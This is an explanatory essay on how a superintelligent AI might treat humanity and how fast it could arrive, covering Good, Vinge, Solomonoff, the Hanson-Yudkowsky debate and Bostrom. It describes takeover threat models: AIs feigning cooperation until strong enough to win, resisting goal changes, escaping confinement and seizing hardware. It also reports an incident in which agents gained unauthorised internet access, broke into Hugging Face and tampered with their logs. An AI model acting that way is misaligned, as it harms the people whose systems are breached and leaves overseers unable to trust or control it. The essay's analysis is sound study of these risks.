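# What a superintelligent AI might do with humanity, and whether it would arrive suddenly

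## The three outcomes and what "fast" means

A superintelligence is an AI, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, including strategy and scientific research. People who write about what such a system would do with humanity mostly expect one of three outcomes: it helps people, ignores them, or eliminates them. The physicist Stephen Hawking named all three in a speech in Lisbon in November 2017 and said that nobody could know which to expect (UPI, 2017). There is also disagreement about whether superintelligence would arrive over many years or within months. The speed matters because it determines how much time people would have to notice and correct a mistake.

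### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how high they set the bar. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition against a rush to build such systems, describes the aim of many leading AI companies as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explicitly includes economic and military ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, set a higher bar for "strong" superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect vastly greater than that of all living people combined. The difference matters because a system that outperforms any one person might still lose a conflict with eight billion people, who have armies,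 laboratories and AIs of their own.

No system meets these definitions in December 2026, but AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it and completes AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI has become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems; on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these. AI does worse where success is hard to check. When the testing organisation METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

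An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. "Goal" here means only the result towards which a system's choices tend, and doesn't imply feelings. A misaligned AI need not be hostile. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) summarises answers to readers' questions in which Hawking said the real danger was competence, not malice.

The worst outcomes are extinction, in which every human dies, and disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues group both under a single "extinction doctrine", arguing that they are similar in magnitude and equally irrevocable. Someone who would rather live comfortably under a superintelligence's care than die might disagree, and the distinction matters when considering what neglect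 by a superintelligence would be like.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes many years. The mechanism most writers have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this loop would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues now use the term for any AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less.

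### What each outcome assumes

Each outcome follows from a different set of answers to four questions.

| | It helps people | It pays people no attention | It eliminates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it want? | What people want, or to do as they ask | Something that has nothing to do with people | Something that has nothing to do with people, or that conflicts with their survival |
| How much power does it have over people? | Any amount | Enough that people can neither stop it nor make it work for them | Enough to overcome all resistance and then manage without human labour |
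| Can other AIs check it? | They need not if its goals are good; if its goals are bad, they must | Possibly, but they have no reason to | No, or they take its side |
| What would sparing people cost it? | Nothing, since their welfare is part of the goal | Very little | More than it will give up |

Neglect and elimination can start from the same goal. Suppose an AI aims only to prove as many theorems as possible. It is indifferent to people, but it needs computers and electricity. If it can get enough of both from deserts or from space, it may leave cities alone. If farmland is the cheapest site for its next solar plant, people are in its way. Amadori and colleagues describe the general worry that most goals a superintelligence might pursue require abundant energy and computing infrastructure, so that at some point the system diverts resources from human use. Their example is an AI that covers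 the planet's surface with data centres. On that reasoning, neglect lasts only while the AI can get what it needs without taking resources that people use. Anyone who expects neglect to last has to explain why sparing people would continue to take few resources, or why the system would care about them at least a little.

Eliminating humanity would require more power than the other two outcomes. A system that kills the people who run its power stations and chip factories soon stops running, unless it has machines to replace them. A misaligned AI without such machines has reasons to cooperate, or to appear to. A system that does not share human goals can therefore still help people, but only while it needs them or is trying to avoid being switched off.

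Other AIs can restrain a superintelligent AI only if they are nearly as capable and would side with people against it. Ten misaligned superintelligences might restrain each other for centuries without any of them considering humanity's interests.

A helpful AI might not help everyone. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first state or company with superintelligence to keep it under control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others combined. Such a system would be perfectly helpful to its owners but might look like a conqueror to everybody else. The physicist Max Tegmark's twelve scenarios for life after superintelligence include an AI held as an obedient captive and one that rules as a benevolent dictator, under which people are well cared for but disempowered.

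Some experts rule out both neglect and elimination because they expect that no AI will ever become powerful enough to choose between them. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "replacement doctrine". It holds that AI will take over many or most human tasks, but separate states will survive, the economy will keep its basic structure and humanity will not go extinct.

Amadori and colleagues reproduce estimates of the chance that humanity dies out after losing control of superintelligence. These range from 0% for Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s. Such figures are rough personal judgements. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate, as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, but that he actually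 thinks the existential threat is above 50%. The two statements cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

### Three things that "fast takeoff" runs together

The researcher Matthew Barnett complained that people would argue for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff and then, when he pressed them, turn out to mean something else. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) lists more than ten definitions. Most of the confusion goes away if one separates how quickly AI capability grows, how far one system gets ahead of all others, and how quickly capability turns into power over the world.

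Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the growth of capability, measuring the time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. These boundaries are more extreme than the ones now common. The starting point of any such measure is hard to fix because AI may pass people in some fields long before others, as it already has in mathematics, in which case no single date marks the arrival of "human-level" AI.

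In the best-known early debate on the subject, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about the size of the lead. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve so quickly that the rest of the world could no longer control it. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a few, would outstrip everyone else. But he still expected very fast change. Barnett points out that Hanson argued that machine intelligence could double the size of the world economy within months, though people often describe him as a believer in slow takeoff.

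Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, thinks much of the present disagreement is about how capability converts into power. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? Believers in a fast takeoff answer that after some months of software improvement the AI would produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. The view Cotra calls slow is that AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chips and factories, and that the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. She suspects that many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely not to stagnate.

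Other recent authors divide the subject in similar ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats progress in AI, an explosion of new technology and an explosion of industrial output as separate stages. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a survey of AI scepticism, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) treats self-improving AI, superintelligence and a rapid transformation of society as three separate claims. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of each but accept the direction. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously but allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators' questions have to be answered.

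An invented example shows how much the three can differ. In January 2030 three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have an AI about as good as a top human researcher.

In this scenario, only capability grows fast. The three AIs rewrite their own training methods, and by June all are superintelligent. None gets ahead, because departing staff and industrial spies bring every new technique to the rival labs within a day. The systems design dozens of cancer drugs and reactors, but drug trials take years, a reactor takes a decade to license and build, and the law allows AIs only to advise, so in 2033 life outside the data centres looks much as it did before.

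In another scenario, only the lead grows fast. Capability rises slowly, and superintelligence takes until 2045. But in March 2030, a war permanently cuts Birch and Cedar off from chips and electricity. Within a week, Alder's AI has no close competitor, though it is no more capable than it was in February. Hospitals and armies still test each new version for years before they rely on it.

In the final scenario, capability grows slowly and the three companies stay level, again until 2045, but the world is set up to use AI. Factories, power grids and drone fleets already take instructions from whichever model their owners choose, and the owners install each new version the day it is released. Each small gain in ability therefore increases what AIs produce and control within days. No single system ever dominates, but people may still find one year that they cannot take back control.

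In practice the three are likely to affect each other. A two-week lead normally amounts to two weeks of progress, but if progress runs fifty times faster, it equals almost two years of progress at the ordinary pace. Fast growth can thus turn a trivial head start into a commanding one, which is why writers so often treat growth and lead as the same thing. But fast growth alone would not be enough for a single system to seize power. That depends directly on the system's lead and on how it could turn ability into force.

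### Why speed bears on the outcome

Suppose that people need six months to discover that an AI has a wrong goal, work out why and retrain it. A twelve-year takeoff allows time for twenty-four successive corrections, while a three-month takeoff ends before the first is complete. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse because the flawed system helps to build its successor. If a new version appears every month, six generations will descend from the flawed system before anyone has repaired it. Chan and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system could deliberately "poison" the development of later ones.

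An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gives some idea of what people might notice. According to Chan and colleagues, the company had set roughly 1,200 internal AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Outside investigators published their own account in August. They had time to investigate, and the agents lacked the means to resist. Much more capable agents, several generations later, might be able to resist an investigation and might not leave time for one.

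Speed also affects how well society can defend itself once it has understood a danger. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace with each other where both are digital. In biology, defence may fall behind. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

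*Redefining Fast Takeoff* summarises Bostrom as arguing that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, since humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem. Some of his readers replied that what matters is how much of the necessary safety work gets done before superintelligence arrives, not how much time passes. This is a good objection, and it applies to both short and long takeoffs. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, a short takeoff may allow more useful work than its length suggests. But a takeoff of thirty years could end the same way as one of three months if nobody does the work, or if companies and armies hand over decisions to AI one at a time because their competitors already have. Amadori and colleagues list this gradual reliance among the ways humanity might lose control.

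## 1965 to 2015: the argument for a sudden takeoff and the first objections

The argument for an intelligence explosion is almost as old as AI research. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker in the Second World War, published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Over the next fifty years, other writers added a timescale, a formula and several reasons to expect a quick explosion, and their critics found most of the weak points that people still argue about.

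### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument about it takes only a few lines, which Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats as the basic case for an intelligence explosion. It has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would do it better than people.
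3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that designs better than any human might not be able to improve on itself by much. Suppose human designers score 100 on a scale of design ability and build a machine that scores 120. That machine builds one that scores 130, and the next machines score 135, 137.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none reaches 140. Good therefore also needed the premise that the gains don't shrink too quickly. The philosopher Chalmers makes this premise explicit in his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

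Good also didn't say how long each step would take. If every new machine needed a new kind of factory, and each factory took thirty years to build, machines would still become far more intelligent than people, but it would take centuries. His argument therefore supports the eventual arrival of superintelligence more strongly than it supports a sudden takeoff. It also assumes that the machine would want to design a successor or that somebody would make it do so, which seems fairly safe given how much companies now spend on trying to make machines do this.

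He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. None did, but he was right to expect that "vast artificial neural circuitry" would matter.

Good was hopeful about the consequences for people. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Quotations can omit this condition, as a page of Good's sayings on the website organism.earth does. Good later became less hopeful. James Barrat, who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, found a note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

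### What Turing and Vinge expected to happen to people

Turing had been gloomier in a 1951 lecture. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage people should expect the machines to take control, a possibility raised in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants destroy their machines to prevent it. Turing didn't say what the machines would do with that control. In a radio talk the same year, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, humanity would feel greatly humbled.

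In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

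Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought human extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening. He imagined a world in which larger minds use human-level minds as components, some of them only to process signals. He also mentioned Good's proposal for a "Meta-Golden Rule", under which beings treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge found the idea wonderful but could not easily say what a superior would gain by following it.

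He also rejected the idea of keeping the machine locked up and only reading its answers. He compared it to a person confined to a house who can communicate only with keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, an hour for the keepers gives the prisoner more than a century to think. The example assumes that the keepers act on what they hear. Keepers who ignored all advice would be safer, but they would have little reason to own the machine. Vinge similarly worried that building rules into the machine's mind that were strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competitors would build versions without them.

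Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. Some researchers thought a single neuron might do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of the early 1990s could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Computers would then become very powerful but stop improving, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing them. He also distinguished a mind's speed, which is all that several of the early calculations measure, from its depth. He pointed out that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never arrive at a human insight.

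### Solomonoff's arithmetic

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training and a pioneer of machine learning, made one of those calculations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he observed that the work of a few thousand creative scientists and engineers halved the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve about every two years.

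Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simplified version. Suppose AI researchers can do all the work needed to make computers faster, and that they themselves run on those computers. They take two years to double computing speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years

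The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings are included. After ten doublings, the researchers run about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and a day and a half remains before the four-year mark. After twenty, they run a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. An infinite number of further doublings would have to fit into those two minutes.

Nobody expects that to happen, and Solomonoff himself wrote that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. The interesting question is how far the process would get before one of its assumptions failed. There are at least six:

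- AI does all the research, so that no slower human step holds it up.
- Researchers who think twice as fast finish in half the time, even if they need experiments, factories or deliveries.
- Each doubling requires the same amount of research as the last.
- Money, materials and energy remain sufficient.
- There is no minimum time for one round of improvement.
- Physics allows computers to keep getting faster.

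The effect of relaxing two of them is easy to calculate. In the table below, the first doubling always takes two years.

| What changes | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Each doubling takes twice as much research as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady growth, with no explosion |
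| Each doubling takes three times as much research as the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Growth slows down |
| No doubling can take less than six months | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 … | 16 times the original speed after 4 years, then a doubling every six months |

The middle rows already contain the whole dispute about diminishing returns. Research on faster chips has become harder over time. Ord notes that keeping up the historical pace has required more and more labour and capital. A minimum cycle time is enough to rule out infinite speed, but a doubling every six months would still be extraordinarily fast. Ord calls the length of a cycle its generation time, which became important in the mathematical models of the 2020s.

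Solomonoff's own model included money. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, counting the human one as 1, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. He then wrote two equations, in which *R* is the rate of spending on AI:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* (the community grows as fast as spending can buy new machines)
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac* (prices fall faster when more researchers are at work)

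The constant *A*, about 0.17, reproduces the ordinary four-year halving of costs when the community stays at its human size. *R* = 1 means spending enough each year, at the initial prices, to match the whole human community. In that case *c* becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. A hundredfold cut in spending makes the explosion take less than five times as long, because falling prices offset much of the cut.

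To put dates on this, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but he expected the price to fall to about $100 million in forty years. If someone then spent $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would arrive about eleven years later. He was prepared to believe in a growth factor of at least 100, and compared the effect to giving humanity relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year. Unlike Vinge, he expected people to remain in charge and use the machines to explain each new technology and predict its social effects. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology they could not understand even with that help.

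### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued over these questions for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They debated again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a rapid, local increase in one AI's ability. The increase would take hours or weeks, and the gains would stay within that AI instead of spreading through the economy. The AI would become far more intelligent than anything else in existence, and could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

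Yudkowsky started from compound interest. Suppose £100 earns £10 a year. If the owner keeps the interest in a drawer, there is £400 after thirty years. If the owner reinvests it, there is more than £1,700. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that human brains had stayed roughly the same while the technology they worked on improved exponentially. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be reinvesting its improvements in the thing that produces them. He expected such a process either to fizzle out quickly or to explode. A smooth, gradual takeoff would require the returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

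Readers objected at once. One pointed out that compound growth can have any rate, whether 3% or 300% a year, so the equation alone doesn't determine whether improvement fizzles or explodes. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if, as he admitted, nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky thought that only a narrow range of the speeds at which a mind could improve would look gradual to humans, and he answered that one can judge a target to be small without being able to predict where a projectile will land. The same reader replied that AI doesn't start at a random speed, because people do the early work, probably for years, and even after that the system depends on the human economy for parts. Yudkowsky's argument about speeds seems to me the weakest part of his case, since a process that begins at human speed has to pass through the intermediate speeds and may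 spend some time at them.

His other evidence came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet only humans build cities and rockets. This might mean that general intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a few final changes make a mind vastly more powerful. Yudkowsky called this only a "light suggestion", because five million years is long enough for many separate adaptations to accumulate. He also argued that, just as four chimpanzees can't match one human, a thousand scientists who exchange papers may not match a single mind that has read and connected all those papers. Solomonoff had made the same point in 1985, when he said he preferred one person with the expertise of two to a pair of experts working together.

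An AI could also improve suddenly by getting more hardware, even without a new idea. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet or rents more cloud computing. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, each later improvement would run on all the new machines and help it find the next. He compared this to piling up uranium, where the reaction stays the same but becomes self-sustaining once there is enough material. The brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

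Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to come when an AI could do AI theory, for example by rewriting the field's standard textbook as well as its own code. One commenter doubted that rewriting code would help much. He wrote that the working program would probably be small and already efficient, and that most of the mind would consist of a huge number of learned connections that nobody, including the AI, could easily understand. Today's neural networks fit that description well. That structure makes direct self-editing harder, but it doesn't prevent an AI from designing a better training method for its successor.

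### Hanson's objections

Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company with a set of tools that help to improve one another. UberTool plans to sell almost nothing and to keep improving its tools in secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, years ahead of everyone else. But it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights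 as well as a few large ones, and these insights usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead. A lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if early wins bring resources for later ones. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy what they need from one another. Farming and industry had both transformed the growth of the world economy, and he thought many groups had shared in each because information leaked more easily than it had earlier in the history of life. He expected AI to follow that pattern, with many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy all improving together.

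Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. Engelbart's tools had helped his colleagues without improving their brains, so this feedback loop was weak. Yudkowsky also thought farming set too low a standard, and that the arrival of human brains was the better precedent. The choice of precedent matters because chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, whereas a company that falls behind can hire its rival's staff, read its papers or buy access to its product.

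### Which predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate began, compares the two men's predictions and finds Hanson's slightly better overall, most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. But modern AI took off in 2012, when researchers trained an image-recognition network on graphics chips, and between then and 2020 the compute used for leading systems doubled about every six months. An AI that needs a warehouse of chips cannot easily appear unnoticed in a basement. However, those warehouses now exist, so there would be plenty of hardware to run a much better algorithm, and Yudkowsky's argument from spare hardware still has some force in this modified form.

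Hanson was also right that designs would converge and improvements would spread. Yudkowsky had concluded in 2008, from the variety of AI systems, that an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Most leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, and a better version of it can help with speech, images and text. It is less clear whether AIs can share what they have *learned*. The review sides with Hanson on this too, because developers routinely adapt one trained network for new tasks. Several commenters disagreed. They noted that two language models can train on each other's outputs but have no practical way to exchange their internal knowledge, and that companies often discard an old model and train a new one. Their objection weakens Hanson's picture of AIs trading skills, but it doesn't imply that a single project would have a monopoly on methods.

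Yudkowsky was clearly right that Cyc, a project to build intelligence by entering facts about the world by hand, had almost no chance. Hanson had thought it promising. Yudkowsky was also right that AI would arrive before computer simulations of scanned human brains, which Hanson thought slightly more likely to come first. One commenter on the review also credited Yudkowsky on the early arrival of AI and the generality of its designs, and credited Hanson on the importance of compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

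Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what the success of AlphaGo Zero showed. DeepMind announced the program in October 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games, and within three days it had overtaken the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to slow AI, yet the program played better because it did without centuries of Go knowledge. He added that the program was simple and had put one laboratory well ahead. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge, so one more example told him little about broad intelligence.

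Hanson's reply was reasonable, since Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself at no risk. DeepMind's later program for *StarCraft II*, a more complicated game with hidden information, was first trained on human matches. DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last either. Facebook released its own superhuman Go program, based on the same method, in May 2018. Language models, which are far more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but they have since gone beyond it in some fields, as the recent proofs of open mathematical problems show. It now seems that general AI has to start from human knowledge, but that the limits of that knowledge are a poor guide to how capable AI will become.

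None of this shows what will happen once AI can do AI research by itself. Progress so far has come from large organisations and a long series of improvements, as Hanson expected, but Yudkowsky expected the sharpest jump to come later, when AI became good enough at AI theory. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would reconsider his view if he saw large, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important architectural feature.

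### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the disagreement into a single line:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom called the effort "optimization power" and the resistance "recalcitrance". The effort includes work by the project's staff, the outside world and the AI itself. Resistance is high when much skilled work yields little progress.

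Suppose, using invented numbers, that people put 9 units of effort a year into improving an AI and the AI itself puts in 1. If resistance is 10, the AI gains 10 ÷ 10 = 1 point of ability a year. Some years later, people still put in 9 units but the AI puts in 91, for a total of 100. If resistance is still 10, ability now rises by 10 points a year. If the easy improvements have run out and resistance has risen to 100, ability rises by 1 point a year, as before. But if resistance has fallen to 1, ability rises by 100 points a year, or about two a week.

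Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point when the AI begins to contribute most of the effort. He expected effort to grow rapidly after it, and he saw several ways resistance might be low around the same time. Researchers might find one last missing insight after everything else was ready, the system might move onto much more hardware, or it might quickly read most of what people have written. He therefore thought a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. Hanson's view that progress depends on thousands of small insights is a reason to expect resistance to stay high. Paul Christiano later built a fuller case for gradual change on related grounds.

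The formula gives no way to choose between them, because nobody has an independent measure of resistance. In practice, one can only infer it by dividing effort by observed progress, which gives little evidence of its value at levels of ability that no AI has reached. Economists and forecasters later tried to estimate something similar, called returns to research, from data.

Bostrom's three takeoff speeds, which range from minutes or days to decades or centuries, also differed in how much people could do in response. In a slow takeoff, they could train experts, test policies and build new institutions. A moderate takeoff would leave time to react, but mostly with existing laws and organisations. In a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late, and the outcome would depend on preparations made in advance. Bostrom also thought a faster takeoff would make it more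 likely that one project gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### From a conditional argument to an overnight jump

Bostrom's argument depends on several conditions, above all on what happens to resistance after the crossover. Popular accounts tended to leave out these conditions and tell a story instead. In January 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part essay on his blog *Wait But Why* that introduced many readers to superintelligence. In one scenario, an AI finally reaches the general intelligence of a four-year-old child. Within an hour it works out a theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

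Urban acknowledged that experts disagreed. In the second part he reported a survey in which the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. From these figures he guessed that the typical expert expected a gap of about twenty years. But a reader could easily forget the survey and remember the scenario in which an AI goes from a four-year-old's intelligence to superintelligence within hours. That scenario also assumes that an AI with a four-year-old's intelligence could begin improving itself, a much lower threshold than the one Yudkowsky set, which was the ability to rewrite a textbook.

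In October 2016 the programmer Maciej Ceglowski attacked the whole argument in a talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He began with the physicists who checked, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and who could trust their answer because they understood the nuclear reactions. He then listed six premises behind Bostrom's conclusion: minds exist; they arise from ordinary physics; many kinds of mind are possible, including some far more capable than ours; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at a computer's pace; and it would want to improve itself. He said these premises led to runaway self-improvement as soon as a computer reached human level.

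None of Ceglowski's six premises is about how hard each improvement would be, although Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about that, and Bostrom had made it the denominator of his formula. Someone could accept all six and still expect a takeoff to last fifty years. Most of Ceglowski's own objections were about other things.

Ceglowski objected that a mind cannot easily operate on itself, just as a brain surgeon cannot improve his own brain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post had already replied that if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether anyone calls the result the same system. Ceglowski also argued that human beings need years of childhood and contact with others to become intelligent, and that an AI might need the same. That may be true of the first system, but Solomonoff had pointed out in 1985 that the second needs little training, because people can copy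 the first one's memory.

Ceglowski observed that the successful AI of 2016 owed its progress to large amounts of data and computing power, and that nothing in it resembled a program rewriting itself. This objection was strong at the time but is weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, though those companies still depend on data and chips. He also doubted that a lone genius could achieve much without the rest of civilisation, just as a castaway, however intelligent, would struggle to build a modern device on a desert island. But an AI's owner can run thousands of copies of it, and an AI with access to the internet and to people willing to work for it would not have to start from nothing.

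Another objection, from Ceglowski, was that a superintelligent AI might not be motivated to conquer the world. He recalled a brilliant roommate who preferred to lie around. A superintelligent AI might be just as idle, but companies train AI to complete tasks and would probably replace a system that didn't.

Ceglowski used examples about animals to argue that intelligence does not automatically bring control over the physical world. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than his cat, he said, but could not have forced it into a carrier. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns, and the birds scattered and mostly escaped. The usual reply is that Hawking could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat, and that a superintelligent AI could likewise act through people, money and machines. The army gave up on the emus because little was at stake, and people have wiped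 out many other species unintentionally, usually by taking the land they lived on.

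## 2003 to 2026: why a superintelligence might eliminate humanity without hating it

Nick Bostrom thought a superintelligence might destroy people in much the same unintentional way. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), he imagined one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goal.

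Bostrom still favoured building a superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. He thought that a system with a friendly goal would keep that goal, and could then protect humanity from other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists.

Later writers turned the example into a general argument with five premises:

1. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
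2. Intelligence alone will not give it good goals, and its makers do not know how to supply them.
3. Whatever its goals are, it will almost always achieve more if it stays in operation and gains resources.
4. People can interfere with it, and they live on resources that it could use.
5. It will behave well until it is strong enough to win, and then it will win.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for weaknesses in this reasoning in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Seven weeks later, Jenner and Treutlein answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets out what would have to go wrong at each stage before an AI could cause extinction.

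### Whether it would pursue goals

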